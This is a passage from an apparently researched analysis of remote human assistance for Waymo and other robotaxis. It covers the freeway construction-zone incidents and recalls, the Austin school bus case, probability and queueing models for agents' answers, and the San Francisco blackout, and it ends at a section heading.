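The next day, a Waymo tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles that were conducting a traffic break on Interstate 280. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in a traffic break, officers weave slowly across all the lanes with their lights on to hold back the traffic behind them. Potter (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that an officer had to swerve in front of the Waymo to slow it down.

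According to recall documents cited in *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, from the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, Waymo changed its operating limits on 6 November to keep cars away from closed lanes, but three more cars entered a coned-off construction area on 9 November. California's freeway ban followed on 11 November, and Waymo suspended freeway rides in its other markets the same day (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

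On 19 November Waymo filed a recall of all 4,488 of its vehicles over the closed-lane problem. It was still working on a permanent remedy when it announced the recall, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the eleven autumn incidents.

Eleven incidents show that the June fix was inadequate, but they are not enough to calculate an error rate. That would require the number of closures that Waymo's cars handled correctly, which the public accounts do not include.

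### Whether the cars asked for help

The June recall report does not establish whether any of the thirteen cars sent a request. The original version does not mention remote assistance. The July version mentions it once, stating that as part of the remedy, Waymo had made operational changes that "enable more Remote Assistance capability" if a car enters a freeway construction zone. This suggests that remote help for cars inside such zones had been limited. For the November incidents, the statements from Waymo and the California DMV that CBS News and Kelety quote do not mention a request either.

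The three main possibilities are that the cars registered no uncertainty and sent no request, that they requested help but entered the closure before an answer came, or that they received a wrong answer. The first fits best with Waymo's statement that its software failed to recognise the zones, but this is an inference. Waymo says it logs every interaction between an agent and a vehicle, and those logs could show which explanation is right.

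An answer could also arrive too late at freeway speeds. A car at 65 mph covers about 29 metres a second, so it would travel 145 metres during a five-second exchange. Even a well-calibrated car would have to detect its uncertainty early or slow down while it waited. The July update, which makes cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone, gives an agent more time and makes any collision less severe.

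### Triggers that do not rely on the car's confidence

If the software can be wrong even when its confidence is high, outside information should trigger some requests for help. Planned closures are the easiest case because road agencies know about them in advance. A company could load them into its routing system and keep cars away, or require confirmation before a car enters a listed section of road. Waymo's operational changes after the spring incidents included better identification of planned construction zones. This approach cannot catch unlisted closures or traffic breaks that officers start without notice.

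Fixed rules can cover some of those. For example, a car could slow down and send a request whenever it detects cones across its lane markings or a police vehicle ahead with its lights on. The rule depends on the sensors detecting the cones or lights, but not on how the software interprets them.

Waymo's other November recall involves a case where such a rule might have helped. In May, one of its cars stopped correctly for a police officer directing traffic at a junction, but passing vehicles then blocked its view of the officer. Once the way ahead looked clear, the car set off without a signal from the officer and hit another vehicle, according to Tiền Phong. A rule could have kept the car stopped until it detected a new signal, or had it ask an agent for help when it lost sight of the officer.

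The drawback of fixed rules is unnecessary requests. Cones stand beside many roads where the correct lane is obvious, and a single closure on a busy route could make dozens of cars request help at once. By the formula, a fixed rule is worth having where errors have serious consequences and the software's estimate of p is unreliable. Freeway construction zones, with workers on foot and traffic at full speed, meet both conditions.

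Where neither the software nor the triggers are good enough, the vehicle has to stay out, as Waymo's cars now do on freeways. California will lift its restriction only after Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action and that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. Those drives could also test the triggers, if Waymo counts the closures that its software misreads without asking for help.

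## Asking the question and checking the answer

When the ADS requests help, it has to ask a question that a human agent can answer in seconds, in a form that software can use. The form of the question affects how easily the agent can make a mistake and whether the vehicle can detect it. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, correctly stopped for a school bus, sent a yes/no question about the bus, received the wrong answer and drove past it.

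### How a request is framed

The simplest request is a yes/no question, such as whether an object is an empty bag. A multiple-choice request might ask which lane the cones are blocking, or which of several paths the car should take. An open request asks the agent to draw a path.

Waymo's agents have tasks that range from checking whether a car is occupied or dirty to suggesting ways around obstacles, according to the company's letter to Senator Markey. Different requests need different tools, and an agent's account gives access only to the tools the agent has passed a test to use.

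A yes/no question is quick to answer, but the agent has no way to express doubt unless the designer adds a "can't tell" button. A multiple-choice question can leave out the right answer, or steer the agent towards a wrong one. Majstorović and Diermeyer's path-choosing system highlights the software's recommended path in green, and the operator presses a key to switch to another. This saves time when the recommended path is good, but a hurried operator may accept a bad one without comparing the others.

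Drawing a path takes longer and demands more of the agent than answering "yes", but a path contains more information, so the software has more to check.

### What the agent sees

Waymo's agents can rewind the camera feeds, which helps with anything that flashes or moves, because a single glance may catch a light between flashes. The 3D picture helps them understand the car's difficulty, but it leaves out any object the software has missed, so an agent has to look for that object in the video.

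Zoox's agents can also see what action the ADS intends to take, so they know what is at stake. An agent asked whether a bus has its lights on might look more carefully after seeing that the car will drive past the bus if the answer is no.

Researchers call an operator's grasp of a scene situation awareness, which the psychologist Mica Endsley divided into three levels. The operator must perceive the relevant things, understand what they mean, and predict what will happen next. With a school bus, that means noticing the red lights, knowing that they require traffic to stop, and expecting children to cross the road.

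Distance makes the first level harder, and the other levels depend on the first. Darken and colleagues found in 2001 that people who watched a remote scene by video did poorly at identifying objects and keeping their bearings.

### An experiment with 34 operators

In *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance*, Schrank, Walocha and colleagues (2023) tested a workplace for operators who remotely help driverless shuttle buses. It had seven screens. Three showed video from the vehicle, and three showed the vehicle's technical state, a list of requests and a map. The operator replied on the seventh, a touchscreen below the others.

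The researchers analysed results from 34 people aged 23 to 31, all with the kind of engineering qualification that German law requires for the job. Each person handled three simulated requests:

- The shuttle had stopped at a puddle because the reflections of buildings confused it, and the operator had to clear it to continue.
- A parked vehicle blocked the lane, and the operator had to set waypoints around it, using the oncoming lane.
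- A road was closed, and the operator had to choose another route.

Participants did each task on its own and then again while listening to a series of digits, one every five seconds. In the easier version, they said whether each digit matched the previous one, and in the harder version, whether it matched the digit two places back. This simulated the load of handling other work at the same time.

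People accepted a request after about six to eight seconds on average, and the extra work did not significantly change this. With no extra work, they then took an average of 33 seconds to clear the puddle, 51 to set waypoints and 46 to choose a route. They took about seven seconds longer with the harder digit task than with the easier one, but the difference from having no digit task was not statistically significant.

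The effect on awareness was clearer. Participants rated their own situation awareness at about 7.6 with no digit task and 6.0 with the harder one, on a scale from −5 to 13. Their reported workload rose from about 6.5 to 10.3 on a scale from 1 to 21. Schrank and colleagues suggest having someone else handle jobs such as talking to passengers, so that agents can concentrate on the vehicle's request.

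The study provides little evidence of how often a trained agent would answer wrongly. It measured speed and self-rated awareness, and people who have misread a scene may still feel that they understand it. The workplace also suggested an action with each request, such as "Give Clearance". Clearing the shuttle was the right answer in the puddle task, so an agent who followed the suggestion without looking would have done as well as one who checked. A test of accuracy would need to include cases where clearing the shuttle was wrong, such as a hole that looked like a puddle.

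### How companies deal with agents' mistakes

Waymo measures how correctly and how quickly its agents respond. Team leaders review samples of their work, and an agent who makes a mistake loses certification immediately and has to retrain before handling live requests again. Waymo does not publish an error rate.

Even if it did, an average could hide frequent mistakes on rare but serious questions, as it can with the software's own error rate.

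Withdrawing an agent's certificate deals with the person who made the mistake, but the next agent will get the same question on the same screen. Aurora says it also investigates how an error happened and may change its tools as a result. May Mobility turns badly handled requests into simulations for training.

Agents' mistakes can also spread to the software. Motional says that path plans reviewed by its agents can become training data, so that its vehicles need less help in future. If an agent approves a bad plan and nobody catches the error, the software could learn to repeat that plan without asking for help.

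Senator Markey asked the companies to describe any crash, disengagement or near miss that remote assistance had contributed to. Motional said it had no such crashes or near misses. Waymo replied on 17 February 2026, five weeks after the Austin incident, and withheld its answer as confidential business information.

### Hints the vehicle can check, and hints it can't

A proposed path is relatively easy to check, because the ADS can compare it with what the sensors detect and work out whether the car can physically make the turns. In Majstorović and Diermeyer's system, the software tests the operator's choice before acting on it. If the choice fails, the system reports an error and tries again.

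A fact is harder to check when the ADS asked for it because its own sensors had not settled the matter. Most requests involve some of each:

| Request | What the ADS can check | What depends on the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Which lane do the cones close? | Whether the suggested lane is physically clear | Which lane the road crew meant |
| Is this object an empty bag? | Its size, position and movement | Whether it is safe to drive over |
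| May the car cross the solid line? | Whether the path is free and wide enough | Whether the exception is justified |
| Is this school bus signalling? | Whether anyone is in the car's path | Whether the car has to stay stopped |

The company letters focus on the first kind of check. Waymo writes that its ADS is designed to refuse unsafe path suggestions, and that the company tests this with every software release. Motional gives the example of an object in the planned path. Both checks protect against collisions, but they do not help if the agent has misidentified a signal or misunderstood a rule.

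In these cases the ADS keeps final authority over the car's movement. But if a car is waiting only because the ADS hasn't determined whether a bus is signalling, an agent who answers "no" removes the reason to wait. The agent's answer then determines what the car does, even though the agent doesn't control the steering or brakes.

The ADS still has some evidence of its own. For example, it may have estimated that the signals were probably on. An answer that contradicts this estimate is more doubtful than one that confirms it, and the software could ask again when the two disagree. It also needs to keep monitoring the bus after it receives an answer, because a bus that was not signalling when the agent looked may start signalling a second later.

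### The Austin school bus

The main public account of the Austin incident is *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) released on 3 March. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street stopped in the right lane to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing, and it had extended both of its stop arms, the signs that swing out from the driver's side. The road had no central divider. It was daylight, the weather was clear and the road was dry.

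An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Three cars then passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it. After stopping, the Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"

Another car passed the bus in the lane to the Waymo's right. An agent in Novi, Michigan, then replied "No". The Waymo set off and passed the bus while its stop arms were still out, and a car behind the Waymo did the same. Six vehicles passed the bus in total, and there was no crash.

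In this case the car detected that it needed help, and its first decision was correct. If nobody had answered and the car had stayed where it was until the bus finished loading, it would have obeyed the law.

The NTSB has not explained why the agent said no. The wording may have contributed, because the prompt combined the questions of whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active. A "no" could mean that it was another kind of bus, that it was a school bus with its lights off, or that the agent had looked at the wrong vehicle, and the software could not distinguish between these. The agent may also have taken the passing traffic as a sign that the bus was not signalling.

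Shepardson (2026) reports in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* that the passing cars prompted the Waymo's question. The NTSB gives the order of events but does not say what triggered it.

Network delay is an unlikely explanation, because the stop arms were still out when the car drove past.

The case is evidence against part of the companies' claim that an ADS will ignore dangerous advice, because this one acted on a wrong answer to its own question. The car might still have avoided a child who stepped in front of it, since Waymo says its cars' collision avoidance kept working during earlier incidents of this kind. But traffic has to stop for school buses partly because children can appear with little warning.

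A car can hit a child even if it detects her as soon as she is visible. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) describes a separate incident on 23 January, when a girl ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near her school in Santa Monica, California. A Waymo car hit her, causing minor injuries. Waymo said the car detected her immediately and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. Waymo used a model to estimate that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

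### The recall before it and the incidents after it

Waymo had already recalled 3,067 vehicles over their behavior around school buses. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company traced the problem to a software release, deployed widely in mid-September 2025, that changed how the automated driving system predicted what other road users would do. While a car waited for a school bus, the system could wrongly classify the car as holding up the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car would drive on to get out of the way.

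Waymo updated the whole fleet between 5 and 17 November so that the cars would prioritize staying stopped for a signalling bus. It decided on 2 December to issue a recall and filed it on 10 December. The company knew of 12 citations related to the fault and no collisions.

The January incident happened eight weeks after Waymo finished the update. The recall report attributes the earlier fault to the software and does not mention remote assistance. Even if the update fixed that fault, a car could still pass a bus because an agent gave it a wrong answer.

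NHTSA had recognised this possibility. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter dated 3 December, it told Waymo to describe how either the ADS or remote assistance decided whether a car could proceed past a stopped school bus. It also asked for video of any remote assistance in the incidents and an account of how Waymo designs changes to the agents' interface.

The incidents continued after the update. Waymo had received its 20th citation in Austin by 1 December, CBS News reports in *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). The school district asked the company to stop operating while children were getting on and off buses, and said Waymo refused. By late January the district had counted 23 incidents, and Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since the previous May, Blad reports.

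On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the recall had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March.

It is unclear how many of the incidents involved an agent's answer. The NTSB describes an answer only in the 12 January incident, and it is still investigating all of them. When the investigation opened in January, Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would put it between early 2027 and early 2028.

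### How much one answer should count

Bayes' rule shows how much an agent's answer should change the software's estimate. Suppose the ADS assigns an 80% probability to a bus signalling, and agents answer such questions wrongly 2% of the time, whichever answer is correct. These numbers are illustrative, since neither the software's estimate in Austin nor the agents' error rate is public.

In 1,000 scenes like this, 800 buses are signalling and 200 are not. Agents wrongly answer "no" for 16 of the 800 and correctly answer "no" for 196 of the 200. So 16 of the 212 "no" answers are wrong, which means that after a "no" there is still a 7.5% chance that the bus is signalling.

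The same calculation is shorter in odds. The odds that the bus is signalling start at 80 to 20, or 4 to 1. A "no" is 49 times more likely when the bus is not signalling, because 0.98 ÷ 0.02 = 49. The odds therefore fall to 4 to 49, which is a probability of 4 ÷ 53, or 7.5%.

An agent who is right 98% of the time can therefore leave a risk much larger than 2%. Software that ignored its own estimate and used only the agent's accuracy would put the risk at 2%, which is correct only if the risk was 50% before the agent answered.

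Whether 7.5% is low enough depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If passing a signalling bus causes a loss of 1,000 units, driving on after one "no" loses 75 units on average. If waiting a little longer loses 5 units, the car should wait.

A "yes" needs much less checking than a "no". It would raise the probability that the bus is signalling from 80% to 99.5%, and a wrong "yes" only makes the car wait unnecessarily. The car can therefore stay stopped on one agent's answer, but may need further confirmation before it drives on.

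### Asking a second agent

If a second agent also says "no", and the two make their mistakes independently, the odds fall by another factor of 49. They are now 4 to 2,401, a probability of about 0.2%. The average loss from driving on is then 1.7 units, less than the 5 units for waiting, so the car can go. A single agent would need an error rate of about 1 in 2,400 to give the same result.

If the second agent says "yes", the two answers cancel out and the probability returns to 80%. The car should stay where it is.

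However, two agents who watch the same video may not make mistakes independently. If glare hides the lights or the camera catches them between flashes, both will miss them. Both may read an ambiguous prompt the same way, and both will see other cars driving past the bus. They also have the same training, which may have left out an unusual pattern of lights. According to Lung and Carlson (2026), *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*, Waymo met Austin's school district in December 2025 to review data on "various light patterns and conditions".

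Suppose the second agent is wrong half the time when the first is wrong. It would then confirm 8 of the 16 wrong "no" answers in the example, along with 194 of the correct ones. The chance that the bus is signalling would be 8 ÷ 202, or about 4%. The second check would roughly halve the risk instead of cutting it by a factor of 45, and driving on would still lose about 40 units on average.

A company can make the two answers more independent by hiding the first answer from the second agent, showing that agent a different camera view or an earlier part of the recording, and wording the question differently. It could measure how well this works by giving two agents the same recorded scenes and counting how often they make the same mistake.

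Second checks also take time and staff, so it would make sense to reserve them for answers that would let a car proceed where a mistake could be serious.

### Better views and better questions

A closer view of the stop arm, or an automatic replay of the last few seconds, would help every agent who receives the question. If this cut the error rate from 2% to 0.5%, a "no" from one agent would leave a 2% chance that the bus was signalling. That is lower than the 4% from two agents who tend to make the same mistakes, and it needs no extra staff. Under the example's assumptions, though, 2% is still too high for the car to go.

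Better views also make a second agent more useful, because they remove some of the reasons both agents would make the same mistake. Better views can't help when something completely blocks the camera.

A designer can also change the question so that the software can check more of the answer. For example, the designer could have the agent mark a school bus's stop arm on the screen and say whether it is out, folded or not visible, instead of asking whether the bus has active signals. The software could then compare the marked area with its own detections, which it could not do with a bare "no". If the agent marked a mirror, this comparison might reveal the mistake. The "not visible" option would also let the agent report that the view was too poor.

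Some companies might go further and use agents only for questions whose answers the ADS can fully check. This would prevent errors like the one in Austin, but it would also give up much of the benefit of asking people. For example, the ADS may never be able to determine from its sensor data which lane a road crew meant to close.

Information from outside the car can provide a check independent of its cameras. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman suggests that Waymo could have used bus positions from online tracking software to avoid school buses. The same data could confirm that a vehicle is a school bus on its route, but couldn't show whether its lights are on.

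### Waiting when a mistake would be costly

For a school bus, waiting is probably the best remedy, because the doubt usually ends when the bus folds in its stop arms and drives away. A car that has stopped for a possible school bus could stay stopped until it detects that the arms have folded or the bus has left, whatever a single agent says. If the bus is signalling, the law requires other traffic to wait too, so the car causes little extra delay.

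This rule would have prevented the Austin violation even with the same agent, video and question. It would also have guarded against the fault behind the December recall, in which the software overestimated the harm of delaying other vehicles.

The rule is less suitable where stopping is dangerous, such as in a fast freeway lane, or where the doubt will not go away. A parked bus with its lights off could hold up a car for hours if the software mistook a reflection for a signal. The rule would need a time limit, after which two agents could review the scene separately or roadside staff could go to the car.

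## What happens while the vehicle waits, and when too many ask at once

A car that has asked for help may keep driving, and it often resolves the question itself as it goes. It may also slow down or stop until the answer comes. Motional says its cars are typically stationary or moving very slowly during these exchanges. A stop of a few seconds rarely matters, but on 20 December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco left many of Waymo's cars waiting at dark traffic lights at once, and the answers took far longer than usual.

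### How long to wait

A designer has to decide what the car does if nobody answers. It could act without help, move out of traffic, or stay put until someone arrives in person. Aurora's trucks are supposed to pull off the road safely. If Motional's agents can't resolve a situation remotely, the car remains in a minimal risk condition and the company may send field staff.

Waymo's cars waited at dark traffic lights. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, that a car with this kind of request waits until an agent deals with it, which "usually happens promptly". Waymo gave no time limit in the filing.

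The rule for when to ask can also set a limit on how long to wait. In the earlier example, a person's help was worth 15 units on average, before subtracting the downsides of asking. Suppose that a car stopped at a junction does 1 unit of harm to other traffic every 10 seconds. A five-second wait does half a unit of harm, so asking is clearly worthwhile, but a 150-second wait cancels the whole benefit. If the operations centre sent its cars the current waiting time, a car facing a ten-minute queue could cross by itself or pull over instead of joining it.

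There is also a dispute about whether a car that stops in traffic to wait has reached a minimal risk condition. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues that the SAE standard needs a minimum requirement for that condition. In his view, a car that keeps moving safely or reaches a proper minimal risk condition while it waits is at Level 4. If it just pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not, it is arguably at Level 3, because it relies on a person to get it out of trouble.

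### When the connection fails

If a Waymo car loses contact with remote assistance, it is supposed to keep driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over. Motional's cars move to a safe position or hold the one they have, and Nuro's come to a "safe state". If an operations centre goes down, Waymo reassigns its work to another, and Zoox can also transfer sessions between centres.

These plans assume that the car can get off the road without advice, as the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey points out in *Remote Back Seat Operators*. That assumption is reasonable for a car on a clear street that asked about a distant object, but weaker for one that asked because it could not find a way through, since the same obstacle may block its way to the kerb.

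Slow connections are a smaller problem. May Mobility told the senator's staff that its worst one-way delay was 500 milliseconds, and Zoox reported 333. A car waiting for advice can tolerate half a second. In San Francisco, requests reached the agents, who could not keep up with them.

### The San Francisco blackout

The power cut followed a fire at a substation belonging to Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), the local utility. According to Smart Cities Dive, the power cut began at 1:09 p.m. and peaked two hours later at about 130,000 customers. Nearly a third of the city lost power, and many traffic lights went dark.

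Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask an agent to confirm it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* says that the company introduced these confirmations as a precaution early in its deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. Waymo says they had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 3 p.m. it began returning cars to their depots, but only because some of its own buildings had lost power. At about 5 p.m. confirmation requests rose far above their usual level and answers slowed. Some cars sat at dark junctions, adding to the congestion.

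Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. It sent a fleet-wide command to pull over and park, then brought the cars back to the depots in waves. Service resumed the next day, except where the power was still out.

Waymo's managers waited to act because they wanted passengers to reach their destinations and because PG&E's estimates of when power would return proved too optimistic, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Phil Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed, and called the episode an "operational management failure". That seems fair for the 55 minutes between the surge and the suspension. But the system was designed to make cars wait indefinitely for a confirmation, and managers had to work around that.

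The city's emergency dispatchers also had trouble reaching the company. KQED reports in *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) that they called its hotline for first responders 31 times, and that one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. Mayor Daniel Lurie said he phoned Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to be taken off the road, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's emergency management department, said problems with the cars began "almost immediately", which is hard to reconcile with Waymo's account of a quiet afternoon.

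The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) counts at least three Waymo cars that directly hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

### How many cars stopped

Axios reports in *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) that on 9 January Waymo declined to tell the commission how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets. Three weeks later, Waymo disclosed 1,593 stops in the affected area. The commission counts a stop if it lasts at least two minutes and the car cannot proceed without outside help.

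KQED and SFCTA both describe this as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but only 829 cars were in the area, so some must have stopped more than once. The total also includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary traffic jams. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. Waymo staff or tow trucks retrieved most of the rest, about 60 cars, and first responders moved two.

The count doesn't show how long each car stood still. A car that blocked a junction for two minutes and one that blocked it for forty each count as one stop. At a hearing in March, Waymo declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

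### How a queue gets out of hand

As a simplified example, suppose 800 cars each meet 12 dark traffic signals an hour, for a total of 9,600 crossings. If 20 agents each take 30 seconds to answer a request, together they can answer 2,400 an hour. A backlog will grow if more than a quarter of the crossings prompt a request.

Waits become noticeable before that point, because requests arrive unevenly. The standard model for this is the Erlang C formula, which call centres use to plan staffing. It gives the probability P that a new request has to wait:

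P = X ÷ (S + X)

X = (Aᴺ ÷ N!) × N ÷ (N − A)

S = 1 + A + A²/2! + … + Aᴺ⁻¹/(N − 1)!

N is the number of agents. A is the workload, which is the number of requests per hour divided by how many one agent can answer in an hour. If 20% of crossings prompt a request, there are 1,920 requests an hour and A is 16. With 20 agents, P is about 26%. Dividing P by the spare capacity of 480 requests an hour gives an average wait of about 2 seconds before an agent picks up the request.

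When 24% of crossings prompt a request, A is 19.2, P is about 80%, and the average wait is 30 seconds, even though the share of crossings has risen by only four percentage points. At 25%, N − A is zero, so the formula no longer works. A team that kept up all afternoon could therefore fall behind after a small change in traffic or in how often the software asks for help.

Erlang C assumes that requests arrive at the same rate however long the queue gets. But cars stuck at a junction cross no more signals, so they stop sending new requests. The true wait at 24% is therefore somewhat shorter than 30 seconds, and the queue eventually levels off even above 25%.

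To find where it levels off, suppose 30% of crossings prompt a request. Each moving car then sends 3.6 requests an hour, so 667 moving cars are enough to keep all 20 agents busy. The other 133 are waiting. The same calculation gives the other rows:

| Crossings that prompt a request | Cars waiting | Time from request to answer | Crossings per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 133 | 3 min 20 s | 8,000 |
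| 50% | 400 | 10 min | 4,800 |
| 100% | 600 | 15 min | 2,400 |

The queue stopped growing only because so many cars were stuck, so a manager who watched only its length might wrongly conclude that the situation had stabilised. The real outcome could be worse than the table shows, because a stopped car can block others, which may then ask for help with the obstruction. Smith noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis in images from San Francisco, and points out that some may have to move before others can.

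The example is busier than the real blackout, when Waymo's cars crossed a little over 7,000 dark signals in the whole day. Confirming every crossing at 30 seconds each would have taken about 58 hours of agents' time, or less than an hour each for a team of about 70, Waymo's usual number on duty.

The number of dark signals therefore probably does not explain the backlog by itself. The requests may have come in a short burst or taken longer to answer at crowded junctions, and some agents may have lacked the certificate needed to answer them. Cars may also have asked about other things. Smith suspects that the industry's systems for sorting and assigning requests are inadequate, which could cause longer delays than a shortage of staff alone.

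### Why average demand misleads

*Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (Goodall, 2024) shows that peak demand for help can far exceed the average. Goodall estimates that 19,072 operators working in shifts could support every vehicle in the United States if all of them drove themselves, needed help once every 397 hours, and occupied an operator for five minutes each time. The 397-hour interval comes from Waymo's 2018 test record in California. However, about 147,000 vehicles are on the road in Boston alone at any moment. If an emergency made them all need help at once, there would be nearly eight vehicles for every operator in the country, including those off shift.

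The low average depends on vehicles needing help at different times. If requests are independent and average 100 an hour, the standard deviation is about 10, so a company with capacity for 130 will rarely get more than it can handle. If the same requests come in groups of 50, the standard deviation is about 71, and the same margin of safety requires capacity for more than 300.

In *Beyond Safety Drivers*, Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019) study this problem for remote support centres. In their main example, one car's request creates a batch of tasks, because software simulates several possible futures and sends each to a different person. They show that when batches are large, the queue behaves like water behind a dam, jumping as each batch arrives and draining between batches. This lets them calculate how often demand will exceed a given number of staff.

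They conclude that, in routine operation, remote centres need far fewer people than putting a safety driver in every car would. But in a blackout, hundreds of cars ask about the same event at once, and a centre has few past cases from which to estimate how large such a batch could be.

*Human in the Loop Automation* (Benjaafar, Wang and Yang, 2025) models a ride service with fewer remote drivers than cars. When demand is low relative to the number of cars, the company can cut the number of drivers substantially with little effect on service. The saving depends on idle cars not needing a driver, so it disappears if every car needs one at once.

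A team could handle more requests if each agent worked on several at once. *Introducing ROADS* (2025) tested this with simulated roadworks and found it feasible within limits. According to the study, the limit depends partly on how long a vehicle can safely go without attention. The participants were also alert and rested, so an agent several hours into a citywide emergency may manage fewer requests at once.

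### When a stopped car does harm

Even one stationary car can be dangerous if it blocks an ambulance. In the early hours of 1 March 2026, a Waymo near a mass shooting in Austin stopped sideways across the road while attempting a U-turn. An ambulance behind it could not get past.

Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* describes what happened next, based partly on a bystander's video. A police officer arrived about 30 seconds into the recording and scanned a code on the side of the car to contact Waymo. He got in about 30 seconds later. While talking to Waymo's staff, he took nearly a minute to switch off the automated driving and move the car into a parking garage. Waymo says the whole episode lasted less than three minutes. The ambulance took another route, and police said there were no serious consequences.

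The rescue procedure worked, but a police officer at the scene of a shooting had to take time to move a robotaxi. Waymo's remote staff could talk him through it but could not drive the car, which is a drawback of the choice not to let them steer. Low-speed remote driving might have cleared the road sooner, though people were milling around the car and Tesla's crashes show that remote drivers can misjudge tight spaces.

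*When Stopping Fails* (2026) finds that in many incidents with stalled vehicles, first responders had to contact remote assistance or disable the automated driving by hand. It proposes better remote support as one way to spare them this work. The blackout shows a limit to that remedy, because remote support itself had become overloaded.

On 8 July 2026 the federal regulator NHTSA (2026) wrote to developers of driverless vehicles that their cars had driven into active emergency scenes and blocked ambulances and firefighters. Some had failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire or traffic cones. The agency called the inability to handle such scenes a "functional insufficiency" and rejected the idea that such scenes were rare "edge cases". It said it would meet the developers by the end of the month to hear their solutions.

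The letter covers two problems that need different solutions. Faster answers would help a car that is stuck and has asked what to do, but not one that fails to recognise an emergency scene and so never asks. The letter also weakens the common defence that a stopped car is at least unlikely to hit anyone, because the car may still keep a paramedic from reaching a patient.

### Telling every car about the outage

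Since December, Waymo has added a way to mark a region as having a blackout, which gives cars there the reason for the dark signals and lets them send fewer requests. It also has alerts for a sudden rise in questions about dark signals. Chinmay Jain, a director of product management at Waymo, said that during a regional outage the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

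This is probably the most effective remedy for a blackout, and it would help more than any plausible hiring plan. In the example, cutting the share of crossings that prompt a request from 30% to 5% would leave 480 requests an hour, enough to keep only four agents busy.

It also removes a human check from hundreds of crossings. Police officers directed traffic at some San Francisco junctions during the outage, and a car that treats such a junction as a four-way stop could drive against an officer's signal. Information about the outage doesn't show whether an officer is present, so the car should still ask for help if it detects someone directing traffic but cannot interpret their gestures.

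A mistaken message to the fleet, such as a blackout region drawn around the wrong streets, could mislead every car in that region rather than just one, as a wrong answer from an agent would. A car can guard against this by using the message only to interpret a signal that its own sensors detect as dark. It should never use the message to ignore a working red light.

### Dropping confirmations the car does not need

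Waymo's cars sometimes request extra checks when they could confidently proceed. These requests do little harm while agents are free, but during a surge each one delays a car that is stuck. The software could raise its threshold for asking as response times lengthen, so that cars drop the least necessary requests first.

This would work for events that nobody has prepared a message for, such as a flood or a stadium emptying early. But surges tend to happen in unusual conditions, when the software's confidence is least reliable. A company could choose never to raise the threshold for the most serious questions, such as those about school buses or emergency scenes.

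### Answering the most urgent cars first

With a priority queue, agents answer a car blocking a fire engine before one waiting in an empty side street. Suppose 133 cars are waiting in the example and 10 of them are blocking emergency routes. Moving those 10 to the front of the queue would let agents start on all of them almost at once and add only about 15 seconds to the other cars' wait.

SFCTA reports that Waymo has since created a triage-type system for operational issues. Such a system has to identify which cars are urgent. A car may detect a siren behind it, but not that the street ahead leads to a fire. City agencies can supply that information if they can reach someone at the company. A 2024 state law required companies to connect first responders to a person within 30 seconds, starting in July 2026. San Francisco's fire and emergency departments also want their "avoid the area" notices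 to go straight into Waymo's software. In March, Waymo would not commit to this.

Priorities can't add capacity. If every junction in a district is blocked, putting some cars first leaves others waiting longer.

### Keeping spare staff, or fewer cars on the road

At a 30% request rate, the company in the example would need more than 24 agents to keep up. It would need more than 40 at a 50% rate, and more than 80 if every crossing prompted a request. Employing four times the usual staff in case of a rare event is expensive, so a company is more likely to keep extra people on call or move them from other duties. Those people would have to start quickly and hold the right certificates. Waymo said in March that it had improved staffing for major incidents but gave no figures.

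Taking cars off the road reduces the load on each agent, just as hiring more agents does. Halving the fleet in the example would let the 20 agents cope until half of all crossings prompted a request. Zoox says it monitors its agents' workload and will make fewer robotaxis available if necessary. This works best early, while the streets are still clear enough for cars to park. By the time Waymo gave its order in San Francisco, some cars had already been standing at junctions for up to an hour.

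### Sending someone in person

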